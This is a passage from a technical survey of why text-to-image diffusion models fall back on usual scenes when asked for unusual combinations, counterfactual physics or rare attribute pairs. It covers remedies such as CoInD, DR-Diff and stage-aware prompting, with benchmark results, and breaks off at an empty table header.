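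It may seem odd that a penalty computed on training pictures could help with a combination that has none. Gaudi and colleagues show how with points on a plane, where one attribute puts a point on the left or right (−1 or +1) and another puts it low or high. The training data leave out the cluster that is both right and high. Every "right" point is then also low, and every "high" point is also left, so adding the ordinary predictions for "right" and "high" produces a blob between those two clusters. If the condition holds for the three known clusters, it fixes the score s of the missing one:

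s(right, high) = s(right, low) + s(left, high) − s(left, low)

The centres combine in the same way: (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1), the centre of the missing cluster. A model could likewise infer how a duck on a lawn looks from images of a duck on a pond, a dog on a lawn and a dog on a pond.

On the uneven digits, CoInD raised accuracy with added predictions from 86.10% to 99.95%. On the unseen combinations of the partial set, it raised accuracy from 7.40% to 52.38% with added predictions and from 33.14% to 68.82% with a single request. The 52.38% is an average over some combinations that came out right more than 90% of the time and others that almost never did. Training a separate diffusion model for each attribute was much less accurate than CoInD, with 82.61% on the uneven set and 10.85% on the partial one, presumably because a network that learns only digits is still trained on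 them in their usual colours.

A standard model does not always fail on unseen combinations. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six attributes such as wall colour and object shape, a standard model trained on a subset of the combinations drew 95.88% of the unseen ones correctly from a single request, and CoInD drew 99.57%. The training combinations changed one attribute at a time from a shared starting point, which may be easier to extend than the digits' pattern of favoured colours. The gap was much larger when the models added separate predictions, with 51.56% correct for the standard model and 91.10% for CoInD.

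### Smiling men

For a test on photographs, Gaudi and colleagues removed every smiling man from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, so that everyone who smiled in the training data was a woman. When they asked the standard model for a smiling man, 2.51% of its pictures showed one, according to a classifier. With CoInD, the figure was still only 8.63%.

Adding the predictions for "smiling" and "male" gave 10.55% with the standard model and 8.79% with CoInD, although the paper claims that CoInD does better on every measure. Separate models for each attribute did best, at 24.20%. However, CoInD's pictures were much closer to real photographs of smiling men than the standard model's, with an FID of 43.76 against 95.41 (lower is better).

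The shortcut became visible when the researchers gave the "smiling" prediction more weight. The men generated by the standard model smiled more, but they also gained long hair, earrings and make-up. With CoInD, the smile widened without these changes. A workshop version of the work, *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (2025), treats such failures to combine attributes as the form that spurious correlation takes in generators.

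### Giving rare combinations more weight

The method that Sakurai and Yamanishi propose, DR-Diff, makes rare combinations count for more during fine-tuning. Each training example gets an importance weight:

w = P(label) / P(label | attribute)

Suppose a training set contains only 3s and 8s, half of them red and half green, and 3s make up 90% of the red digits and 10% of the green ones. Then half of the set is 3s. A red 3 gets the weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a green 3 gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Red 3s are 45% of the pictures and green 3s are 5%, but after weighting each group counts for 25%, as it would if digit and colour were independent.

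DR-Diff starts from an existing model, whose noise prediction is ε_base, and trains it towards a corrected target:

ε_target = ε_base + η · w · (ε − ε_base)

Here ε is the noise the program added, and η is a step size. If the network learned this target exactly, its error on a combination would be the old error multiplied by 1 − ηw. The error shrinks as long as ηw is between 0 and 2, so η has to be below 2/max w, which is 0.4 when the largest weight is 5.

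| Combination | Weight | Error left at η = 0.2 | Error left at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | 0.56 | 89% | 72% |
| Green 3 | 5 | 0% | 150%, in the opposite direction |

In their experiments, Sakurai and Yamanishi set η to 1, which capped the weights at 1.9. In the example, this cap would leave a green 3 with an error 90% as large as before, but in the opposite direction, so the guarantee is weakest for the rarest combinations. But a network fine-tuned only briefly will not reach its target exactly, so the trained model may do better than calculated.

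On rare combinations in two synthetic datasets, DR-Diff reduced the median distance from the true samples from 0.73 to 0.72 on the first and from 4.79 to 3.66 on the second. Training a new model with the same weights gave similar results (0.70 and 3.77) but took 100 to 200 passes through the data, while DR-Diff needed 40 additional passes starting from the existing model. Replacing the weights with random numbers removed most of the gain on the second dataset.

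The method assumes that every combination occurs at least occasionally. If the training data contains no green 3, calculating the weight means dividing by zero, and there is no picture to apply it to. DR-Diff therefore could not have helped with the smiling men. Reweighting also doesn't help if the model already predicts the noise accurately for a rare combination, because the best prediction for a green 3 does not depend on how common green 3s are.

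The two tests on real data used law students' records (LSAC) and online comments converted to vectors (Jigsaw), and neither involved generating images. The researchers generated extra examples with DR-Diff, retrained a classifier on them and compared its false positive rates between groups, in a single run. On LSAC, DR-Diff reduced the gap between white and non-white students from 0.511 to 0.437, but duplicating the misclassified records reduced it to 0.305. On Jigsaw comments that mention Black people, DR-Diff narrowed the gap from 0.082 to 0.046, while duplication widened it.

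### What a diffusion model learns first

Some override failures disappear with more training. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on circles and triangles that were large or small and red or blue, with most of the training pictures red. The model had learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but at the tenth it still drew mostly red objects, even when asked for blue. At around the twentieth pass, it began to draw blue in combinations that differed from a training combination in one attribute. Combinations that differed in two attributes took until about the fortieth. Similarly, on CelebA, the model learned to draw women, the majority, before men.

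More training did not help when the data never separated two attributes. In another of their training sets, one input value occurred only with small triangles. The model then drew small triangles when that value came with a request for a small circle. Fine-tuning on some of the missing combinations did not solve the problem, and in some runs it made the model fail on combinations it had previously drawn correctly.

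A model may learn colour before shape. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) varied how much an attribute changes the pixels, for example by increasing the contrast between the red and the blue. The larger the difference, the faster the model learned the attribute. This fits a loss based on squared pixel error, because a larger visible difference leaves more error to remove. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) predicts that the error on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again early in training, and reports the same pattern in diffusion models conditioned on text. A researcher who tests a model only once during training could therefore mistake a temporary failure for a lasting one, or miss it.

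In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a denoiser on small greyscale photographs without captions. They also tested it on artificial images that matched the photographs only in the average value of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the denoiser did equally well on both, so it was not yet using more complex structure. After that, it did better on the photographs.

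They proved that a simplified model learns in a similar order. Learning pairwise correlations takes a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, d, whereas a more complex pattern can require at least on the order of d³. If the complex pattern is correlated with a simple one, however, the number needed falls to order d. For captioned pictures, which these experiments did not test, this might mean that a model learns a broad expanse of blue before it learns the outline of a duck, and that the blue speeds up learning the duck.

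### From attribute lists to web captions

The argument about uneven data applies to captions as well as to digits and lists of attributes, and captions from the web are certainly uneven. Gaudi and colleagues found the effect in Stable Diffusion v1.5 after fine-tuning it on CelebA with the attributes written out as captions. When they added the model's predictions for "Photo of a smiling celebrity" and "Photo of a male celebrity", 14.19% of the pictures showed a smiling man after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 49.15% with CoInD.

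Given a single caption asking for a smiling male celebrity, the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion succeeded 56.57% of the time even without CoInD, compared with 2.51% for the small model. Stable Diffusion had almost certainly seen smiling men before the fine-tuning, so the combination was not new to it. A small model's low scores on combinations it has never seen are therefore a poor guide to large models, whose training data contain many more combinations, though they may still be relevant to unusual requests.

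The remedies are harder to transfer to models trained on web data than the diagnosis is. Both need every training image labelled for a fixed list of attributes, but web captions mention only a few things. Both also assume that attributes should vary independently, which is reasonable for digits and colours but less so for beards and gender, and someone would have to judge this for every pair. Real prompts also pass through a text encoder, which may mix attributes together. Okawa and colleagues used attribute lists to rule out that possibility, and they warn against applying their findings directly to large models.

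Gaudi and colleagues conjecture that larger datasets alone will not let models combine attributes arbitrarily. The violation on the even digits gives this some support, since every combination was equally common among those digits. But the standard model still drew them almost perfectly from a single request, which is how most people use a text-to-image model.

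## Usual scenes that override unusual requests

In 2023, Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion, all drew iced coke in a glass when the prompt was "a tea cup of iced coke". The prompt names the container, and neither coke nor a tea cup is hard to draw, so this is a case of the usual scene overriding the request.

The models trained on coloured digits received a list of attributes, whereas these models received a sentence. A text encoder turns the sentence into vectors, and a denoiser builds a picture from those vectors. Either component could add an association between coke and glasses, and there is evidence for both.

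### Iced coke in a glass

The example comes from *Lost in Translation* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which attributes the failure to a glass that the prompt doesn't mention. The paper assumes that iced coke usually appears in a glass in the training pictures. This is plausible, but the paper does not count glasses and cups to check it. In this explanation, once the model has drawn the glass that goes with the coke, a tea cup is redundant because it serves the same purpose.

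To find more cases, the researchers searched public collections of captions and prompts and picked 50 pairs of things that image models failed to combine. They showed examples to the language model GPT-3.5, explained the pattern and asked for more, which gave them 499 pairs. GPT-3.5 also wrote five prompts for each pair. Image models made four pictures per prompt, and people judged all 9,980 pictures. For 272 pairs (55%), none of the 20 pictures was correct.

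That figure covers only pairs that models had already got wrong when the prompt simply named the two things. The researchers were using GPT-3.5 to search for failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often unusual requests fail in general. It does suggest that such pairs are easy to find. When GPT-3.5 proposed six new types of mismatch, such as jewellery in unsuitable storage, 63 of the 90 pairs the researchers tested never came out right. Some of the pairs were also less unusual than intended. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 "mojito, highball glass" as an example of a drink in an unconventional container, but bars normally serve mojitos in highball glasses.

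From the 272 pairs, the researchers kept 173 that fitted their explanation. Of these, 58 put a drink in the wrong container, 52 put a local dish in a foreign place, 36 put an animal in the wrong habitat and 27 combined mismatched clothes. The researchers had chosen only pairs on which SDXL failed. Attend-and-Excite, which adjusts the denoiser's attention so that it does not neglect objects in the prompt, helped little. DALL·E 3 did much better, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the detailed captions in its training data. This makes sense if the captions mention the container, because a model can then learn to draw a glass from the word "glass" and rely less on inferring it from "coke".

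A longer version of the paper, *Latent Concept Misalignment in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), repeats the tea cup test with the versions of DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 available in July 2024. They still did poorly on the plain prompt, though DALL·E 3 improved somewhat when GPT-4 first rewrote the prompt in more detail. The studies in the rest of this section also used models released by 2024, so their scores may not apply to the newest models.

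### Correlated words in the text encoder

Stable Diffusion can also omit an object from an ordinary request. In *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), Tong, Zhang and colleagues asked version 1.5 for "rusty tracks with an old train" and got tracks without a train. When they asked for "an old train with rusty tracks", they got both. The two prompts mean the same thing, but the text encoder gave the denoiser different vectors for them. The denoiser drew a train beside tracks for the second prompt, so an inability to do so can't explain the missing train.

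Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, in which each word's vector is partly a weighted mixture of information from that word and the words before it. So only the later noun's vector can include information from the other noun. Tong and colleagues compared the weights of the two nouns in the later noun's mixture.

| Prompt | Later noun | Weight on earlier noun | Weight on itself | Ratio |
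|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an old train with rusty tracks" | tracks | 0.0444 | 0.0769 | 0.57 |
| "rusty tracks with an old train" | train | 0.0611 | 0.0550 | 1.11 |

In the prompt that failed, "train" gave more weight to "tracks" than to itself. Tong and colleagues conclude that its vector became too similar to the vector for "tracks". The denoiser's attention maps fit this account. The maps for the two words gradually settled on different parts of the picture when the prompt succeeded, but stayed almost identical to the end when it failed, and the picture contained no train.

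Tong and colleagues call this a unidirectional correlation because trains need tracks, but tracks are often empty. This correlation may also explain the failure even if the encoder's weights played no part. Photographs of rusty tracks probably show a train less often than photographs of tracks in general, so the usual scene for the opening words has no train. The ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two nouns together received only about 12% of the weight in each prompt.

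Changing the weights is a better test than observing them. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned one attention layer of the text encoder and left the denoiser alone. If A[i, s] is the weight that word i gives to word s, the loss for the train prompt is:

A[train, tracks] − min over s of A[train, s]

Training lowers the weight on "tracks" towards the minimum weight among the words from the start of the prompt up to "train". The researchers then selected the version of the encoder that reduced this link the most while changing the other weights as little as possible.

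The test of the method used 30 prompts, with 50 pictures for each. A vision-language model described each picture, and an automatic score measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The score rose from 75.74 to 76.35, a small change compared with its standard deviation of about 2.3. Other measures improved more. FID, measured against pictures that showed everything in the prompt, fell from 290.57 to 243.11. People who compared pictures for three pairs of objects rated the match with the prompt at 3.60 out of 5, up from 1.86. None of these measures gives the share of pictures with a missing object.

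Some of the improvement came from a change to guidance. During sampling, Tong and colleagues used the fine-tuned encoder for the prompt and the original encoder for the empty prompt, which exaggerated the difference between the two encoders. When they used the fine-tuned encoder with ordinary guidance, some pictures were complete but others had an implausible layout. The experiment still supports a role for the text encoder, because every change was on the text side. The method is limited as a remedy because it requires knowing in advance which object will go missing.

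### CLIP and word order

CLIP is often described as treating a caption partly as an unordered set of words, and its training may explain why. CLIP learns to match each caption to the right picture among many unrelated ones. Knowing which things the caption mentions usually helps, but how those things relate rarely matters, so an encoder could learn this task well without tracking which description belongs to which object.

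*A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) gives some indirect support for this view. When prompts named two objects, Stable Diffusion blended them in 20.25% of cases and left one out in 67.50%. We would expect blends if the vectors recorded that a cat and a dog were both present but did not keep their features separate.

Word order still affects the picture, even when it makes no difference to the meaning, as in "a cat and a dog". The same experiment found a bias towards the first-named object by a factor of 2.3, probably again because each word's vector draws only on earlier words, so the first object's vector contains nothing of the second. An encoder can have this fault and also ignore order where it does change the meaning.

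A general bias toward the first-named object could also partly explain the failure in the train example, because the train was missing when it came second. Tong and colleagues' remedy would work in either case, since it reduces the influence of an earlier word on a later one. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to test pairs of unrelated objects in both orders for comparison.

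*A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* also masked the vectors of all the words in the prompt, leaving only the markers that open, close and pad it. Stable Diffusion could still draw things from the prompt, because the markers after the words had absorbed information from them. Blends became rarer, omissions became more common, and the preference for the first object weakened. So a word's meaning is also carried by vectors at other positions, which matters for how we read attention maps.

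### Contextual contradictions in the denoiser

*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik et al., 2025) describes a conflict with the same structure as the iced coke example. FLUX often draws "a butterfly is in a bee's hive" as a butterfly on a flower. A butterfly can be in a hive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, and a flower does not fit inside a hive. By the paper's definition, A contextually contradicts B if the model associates A with some C that conflicts with B. A direct contradiction, such as a girl who smiles and frowns at once, has no such unstated third element.

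They also report that the prompt "a duck" almost always produces an image with water, so the pond in the example is a real default.

Huberman and colleagues used the denoiser's attention maps to see where these associations act. In a picture of "a howling wolf", the word "howling" strongly influenced the wolf's mouth and also the moon. The word "dragon" influenced flames that the prompt had not requested. For "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" influenced it more, and the woman held a pen.

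The associations override the prompt mostly in the early steps of generation. With the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", FLUX's first estimates of the finished picture already showed a night sky and a moon. Later steps added detail to this night scene, even though "midday" was in the prompt throughout.

Broad features, like the blue around the duck, appear first because they show through heavy noise. If each value in a 64 × 64 patch has independent noise of size σ, the noise in the patch's average is only σ/64. A sky's overall brightness is therefore detectable while noise still completely hides a wolf's fur. During sampling, the denoiser has to determine the sky's appearance when it has little information besides the prompt and its usual associations.

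Once the sky is dark, the noisy picture itself is evidence for night. The denoiser predicts the noise that best explains its input, and by then too little noise is left to make a bright midday sky look dark, so a night scene is the best explanation whatever the prompt asks for. Huberman and colleagues conclude that later steps cannot revise a layout. Strictly, the argument shows only that a reversal is very unlikely, but the practical consequence is the same.

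Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, measured when, during image generation, FLUX determines whether an object will appear. They used prompts with two objects and checked at each step whether each object was visible in the model's estimate of the finished picture. In the early steps, the estimate matched the final picture on whether an object was present only 40.9% of the time, mostly because objects that would appear later were not yet visible. In the intermediate steps, it matched 96.5% of the time, and an object still missing by then was very unlikely to appear.

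### Stage-aware prompting

If the damage happens in the first few steps, a different prompt for those steps might prevent it. For the wolf and the bat, Huberman and colleagues began with a prompt for a dog and a bird at midday. Neither animal is strongly associated with night, so FLUX laid out a daytime scene with one animal on the ground and another in the air. They then switched to the original prompt. The dog became a wolf and the bird a bat, while the sky stayed bright.

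The substitute has to leave room for the real object. When the researchers replaced the bat with a rat, the layout had nothing in the air, and the resulting image showed a sitting wolf with bat wings.

Stage-aware prompting uses the language model GPT-4o to choose up to three prompts and the steps at which to switch between them. GPT-4o receives 20 worked examples and a rough timetable for FLUX's 50 steps, in which the scene and its main colours form in steps 0 to 2, the shape and pose of objects in steps 3 to 6, their identity and material in steps 7 to 10, and fine details after that. For "a cockatoo parrot swimming in the ocean", the prompt starts with a duck, changes to a parrot at step 3 and specifies the cockatoo at step 6. Starting with a duck helps because ducks are associated with water, although the same association interferes with prompts for a duck on a lawn.

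Zhao and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler version with SDXL. They started with the object that tends to go missing, such as the tea cup, and used automatic scores to search for the best moment to introduce the full prompt. This produced at least some correct pictures for more than half of their 173 difficult pairs.

Huberman and colleagues tested stage-aware prompting on Whoops!, a set of 500 prompts that defy common sense, and on a subset of 100 difficult ones they called Whoops-Hard. They also made ContraBench, a set of 40 prompts that people selected as clear contextual contradictions. GPT-4o scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt, and the researchers multiplied the average by 20.

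| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.85 | 44.3 | 57.16 |
| FLUX, stage-aware prompting | 85.10 | 62.13 | 66.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.63 | 55.73 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, stage-aware prompting | 85.87 | 64.40 | 65.33 |

On Whoops-Hard, FLUX's average rose from 2.2 to 3.1 on the original scale. A 2 means the picture badly misrepresents important parts of the request, and a 3 means the main subjects are present but an important attribute or action is wrong. The method helps a great deal, but many pictures still do not match their prompts.

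The gain of nearly 18 points probably overstates the benefit. ELLA, an older model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored almost 10 points lower than FLUX on the full set of 500 prompts but slightly higher on the hard 100. This suggests the subset contains many prompts that are difficult for FLUX in particular. Stable Diffusion 3 gained 8.7 points on the same subset, and both models gained between 7.8 and 9 points on ContraBench.

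Whoops-Hard also contains prompts that have little to do with usual scenes. Drawing a crab with four claws requires counting, and drawing an upside-down carafe that does not pour requires breaking a law of nature. ContraBench tests associations more cleanly, but it is small.

GPT-4o both wrote the substitute prompts and scored the pictures, so its scores could be biased towards its own interpretation of a request. Two other results reduce this concern. When the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the substitute prompts, FLUX still reached 59.53 on Whoops-Hard and 61.16 on ContraBench. In a separate study, 61 people judged that the stage-aware picture matched the prompt better than FLUX's in 81% of comparisons, and better than Stable Diffusion 3's in 70%.

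Some automatic scores may share the generators' associations, so the choice of scorer matters. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIPScore, which measures the similarity of CLIP's vectors for a picture and a text, could give a low score for "iced coke" to a correct picture of iced coke in a tea cup. It gave a higher score when the coke was in a glass.

As expected, the timing of the switches mattered. Shifting them by up to one step made almost no difference on Whoops-Hard (62.06), but shifting them by up to two steps lowered the score to 58.46. In individual examples, introducing the full prompt almost immediately left the original conflict in place, and introducing it at step 14 changed only small details. Stage-aware prompting did little harm on simple prompts with no contradiction, scoring 93.06 compared with 93.46 for ordinary FLUX.

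Huberman and colleagues attributed 63.3% of the method's remaining failures to a poor substitute prompt, 33.3% to limits of the image model and 3.3% to a badly timed switch. They did not report the number of cases, but these percentages would fit 19, 10 and 1 out of 30. Correcting the substitute prompt by hand often solved the problem, for instance with a man welding without a mask.

Some of the failures attributed to the image model may come from shortcuts. For example, FLUX could not properly draw a man jumping into an empty swimming pool, even with a suitable substitute prompt. This could be a general weakness, or the link between pools and water could be too strong for this method to overcome.

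FLUX similarly associates subjects with styles. It tends to draw ordinary subjects realistically but often draws fantastic ones, such as a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, as cartoons. It sometimes did so even when the prompt asked for a photorealistic picture. Stage-aware prompting usually kept the picture realistic, presumably because the early prompts described scenes that could appear in a photograph.

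### Do attention maps show the cause?

Both accounts rely on attention maps, which are easy to overinterpret. A map shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply, so a large weight does not always mean a large effect on the image.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, because attention depends on the partly generated image as well as on the words. Once a pale disc has appeared in a night sky, that region may give more weight to "howling" because howling wolves and moons often appear together in the training data. The map would then look as though "howling" had produced the moon, even if something else had. Similarly, the nearly identical maps for "train" and "tracks" could be a result of the train's absence, since no region of the image shows a train that would match the word "train".

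The map for a word such as "dart" may also miss some of that word's influence. The text encoder has already mixed information from the different words, and the masking experiment showed that the closing and padding markers carry some of it too. A more direct test of the association between howling and the moon would be to generate many images of wolves with and without the word "howling" and compare how often a moon appears.

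Baek and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell, from a word's key vector inside FLUX, whether the object it named was missing from the picture. The best classifier was right 91.0% of the time. This alone would have shown only that the vectors reflect the state of the picture. The researchers then changed the attention itself by shifting the key vectors during sampling, away from their average for objects that had appeared and towards their average for objects that had not.

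Every object is missing at the start of sampling, so the vectors are in this same state before the model forms an object. Prolonging that state seems to keep the model working on the object, which may be why this direction helps even though it sounds wrong. FLUX's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.61 on prompts with two to six objects, and from 0.18 to 0.40 on those with six. Key vectors help determine the attention weights, so this is fairly good evidence that attention to a word affects whether the object appears.

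The result does not confirm that "writing" pushes out "dart". Baek and colleagues found the shift using prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", which have no obvious usual scene to override them. FLUX scored only 0.81 even on two-object prompts of this kind, so some objects go missing without any shortcut.

### Whether the two accounts add up

The wolf experiment gives some information about how the text encoder and the denoiser each contribute to the association between howling and night. After the switch, FLUX received the full prompt, including the word "howling", for most of its steps. If the vectors for that prompt were enough to produce a night scene at any step, the sky should have turned dark. It stayed bright, so the association must act early to determine the scene.

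The experiment doesn't show whether the link between wolves and night is in the text vectors, the denoiser's weights or both, because replacing "wolf" with "dog" changed the text encoder's output as well as the denoiser's first steps.

CLIP's text encoder is unlikely to be the only reason models override unusual requests. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 also use a larger encoder trained on text alone, yet they do it too. Both models process words and image patches together in one sequence, so the text vectors keep changing as the picture forms. Interpreting the prompt and drawing the picture are therefore less separate steps than in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

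*Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (2025) splits a caption into simpler parts and supplies them at different stages. It recovers details that the model missed when given the ordinary caption, such as a pink ribbon bow. Because the method changes both the form and the timing of the text, the result is compatible with either account.

The two accounts seem to describe successive parts of the same failure. If the text encoder gives "train" a vector very close to that of "tracks", the early steps may leave no separate space for a train, and the later steps cannot add one. A denoiser with its own strong associations could cause the same problem even if the vectors were distinct. Researchers could estimate how much the encoder and denoiser each contribute by applying Tong and colleagues' encoder and stage-aware prompting, separately and together, to the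 same model and prompts. If the causes are partly independent, combining the remedies should work better than using either alone.

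## Pictures of worlds with altered natural laws

A butterfly in a beehive is unusual, but it breaks no law of nature. A person standing on the water of a swimming pool does, and a model has probably seen few pictures of it. Whoops! includes some impossible scenes among its odd ones. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, built a whole benchmark of them, called CF-World. (The turkey is a philosophers' example. It expects food every morning because the farmer has always fed it, until the farmer kills it.)

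### Three prompts for each scenario

CF-World has 1,092 scenarios with three prompts each, for a total of 3,276. In one scenario, the factual prompt describes a person wading in a swimming pool. The stated-outcome prompt adds the altered law that water has infinitely strong surface tension and describes the visible result, a person walking on the water. The inferred-outcome prompt gives the same law and scene but omits the result, which the image model must infer. The language model Gemini-3-Pro drafted the scenarios, and five of the paper's authors filtered them.

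If a model fails even when the prompt states the outcome, failure to infer the outcome is probably not the main problem. A further drop when the model has to infer the outcome points to a problem with inference. This comparison doesn't separate the two problems perfectly, because the wording of a prompt can also favor the ordinary outcome. For example, "wading" normally means walking through water, so a model that draws the person's legs below the surface is following that word as well as the ordinary law.

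Two judge models, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, scored every picture from 0 to 1 by answering a weighted list of questions. The main visible outcome has a weight of 12 to 16, the consistency of the whole scene with the law 7 to 9, and technical quality 1 to 3. A sharp picture that doesn't show the altered law can still score up to 3/22, or about 0.14, so scores near that level are close to complete failure.

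A counterfactual picture, one made under an altered law, scores zero if the same model's factual picture scores below 0.5. This stops a garbled picture from passing as altered physics, but it also means that a low counterfactual score can partly reflect trouble drawing the ordinary scene. The researchers chose the threshold by asking people whether the main subjects were recognisable in 150 factual pictures, and a cut-off of 0.5 matched their answers 94.0% of the time.

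The judges' ratings matched human ratings fairly well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two human raters scored 0.85 with each other. Compared with the raters' average, Gemini scored 0.71 and Qwen 0.76. Agreement was lower on the stated-outcome prompts, at 0.58 for Gemini and 0.70 for Qwen.

### Scores for open and closed models

| Model | Method | Factual (Qwen) | Stated (Qwen) | Inferred (Qwen) | Factual (Gemini) | Stated (Gemini) | Inferred (Gemini) |
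|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | diffusion | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Z-image | diffusion | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| FLUX.2-dev | diffusion | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-Image | diffusion | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Show-o2 | unified, diffusion | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| BAGEL | unified, diffusion | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
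| BAGEL-CoT | unified, diffusion | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| OmniGen2 | unified, diffusion | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | unified, discrete diffusion | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | unified, not diffusion | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Nano Banana | undisclosed | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Nano Banana Pro | undisclosed | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
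| GPT-Image-1.5 | undisclosed | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Seedream 5.0 | undisclosed | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Lei and colleagues sort the open models into "diffusion" and "unified". A unified model handles both text and images in one system, and it may also generate images by diffusion. Show-o2, BAGEL and OmniGen2 do so, and Lumina-DiMOO uses a discrete form of diffusion that fills in masked pieces of the image. Janus-Pro-7B predicts pieces of the image one after another and is the only open model in the table that uses no form of diffusion.

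The paper also reports a Prior Resistance Rate, which is the stated-outcome score divided by the square root of the factual score. For SANA 1.5 under Qwen, this is 0.36/√0.83 ≈ 0.40. Dividing by the square root raises the rate of a model with a weak factual score less than dividing by the score itself would. The rate adds little because the open models' factual scores are close together, so it ranks them almost exactly as the stated-outcome score does.

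A similar figure for inference, the Reasoning Retention Rate, divides the inferred-outcome score by the square root of the stated-outcome score. This rate can be misleading. Averaged over five random seeds, Qwen-Image scores lower than FLUX.2-dev on both kinds of counterfactual prompt, but its stated-outcome score is so much lower that its rate is higher (0.419 against 0.394).

A model that is better than another at ordinary scenes may still be worse at counterfactual ones. Over the five seeds, the same two models averaged 0.837 (Qwen-Image) and 0.815 (FLUX.2-dev) on factual prompts. On counterfactual prompts that stated the outcome, Qwen-Image averaged 0.338 and FLUX.2-dev 0.425.

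For nearly every model, the largest drop is between the factual prompts and the prompts that state the outcome. Under Gemini, FLUX.2-dev loses 0.35 there and another 0.20 when it has to infer the outcome. The larger drop is consistent with a tendency to draw the usual scene regardless of the prompt, but a person on top of the water may also be harder to draw than a person in it. The stated-outcome prompts also require some inference, because the rest of the scene has to obey the new law too, and that part carries 27% to 41% of the score's weight. Counting how many of the failed pictures show the ordinary outcome would help separate these explanations. In the pool example, most models drew a person sinking into the water.

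### The closed models' lead

All four closed models beat every open model on both kinds of counterfactual prompt, under both judges. Qwen and Gemini-3-Pro both ranked Nano Banana Pro first, so its lead can't be explained by Gemini-3-Pro being closely related to it. Gemini's stated-outcome scores were also higher than Qwen's by about as much for GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 5.0 as for Nano Banana Pro.

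Lei and colleagues suggest that training data and architecture may explain the lead, but this is difficult for outsiders to check. Another possibility is that some closed systems reason in words before or while they draw. *Banana100* (2026) describes Nano Banana Pro as a reasoning model that produces a reasoning trace with each picture but shows users only a summary.

BAGEL gives a cleaner test of this, because BAGEL-CoT is the same model with an added written reasoning step. Over five seeds, that step raised the inferred-outcome score from 0.172 to 0.285. The stated-outcome score rose slightly more, from 0.295 to 0.435, although those prompts already contain the main answer. So the written reasoning must do more than work out the outcome. It may restate the request in more visual detail, which also helped DALL·E 3 with the tea cup. But *PICABench* (2025), a test of image editing, includes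 a case in which BAGEL worked out the right result in text and then failed to draw it.

Tests of newer models suggest that they can sometimes draw impossible outcomes but often struggle to infer what the outcome should be. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports informal, single trials of GPT-Image-2 and a Seedream model. Both correctly drew a bathroom mirror that reverses the left-to-right order of the objects in front of it, which a real mirror does not do. Seedream failed a second task, which asked for the final position of marked teeth on three meshing gears and required a calculation under ordinary mechanics. *GenOlympiad* concludes that a task is too weak if the final picture can be described in words, because an agent can work out the answer and rewrite the prompt. Such a rewrite would turn one of CF-World's inferred-outcome prompts into a stated-outcome prompt.

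*GenPuzzle* (2026) tests models on visual puzzles that don't alter natural laws. Seedream 5.0 Pro scored highest overall, with 41, ahead of Nano Banana 2 with 32 and GPT Image 2 with 29. Seedream's scores ranged from 96 on sudoku to 2 on a spatial task, so how well it infers an answer depends heavily on the kind of puzzle.

Weaker evidence suggests that a preference for familiar features persists. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to make pictures such as animals with an altered number of legs, and rejected some of them. The researchers consider the rejections consistent with such a preference, but they also rejected pictures for being ambiguous or badly drawn.

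### Symbols, rare pairs and replaced nouns

Lei and colleagues ran three further tests on the open models to find out why they fail. Qwen scored all of them.

| Model | Ordinary rule | Altered rule | Common pair | Rare pair | Original noun | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
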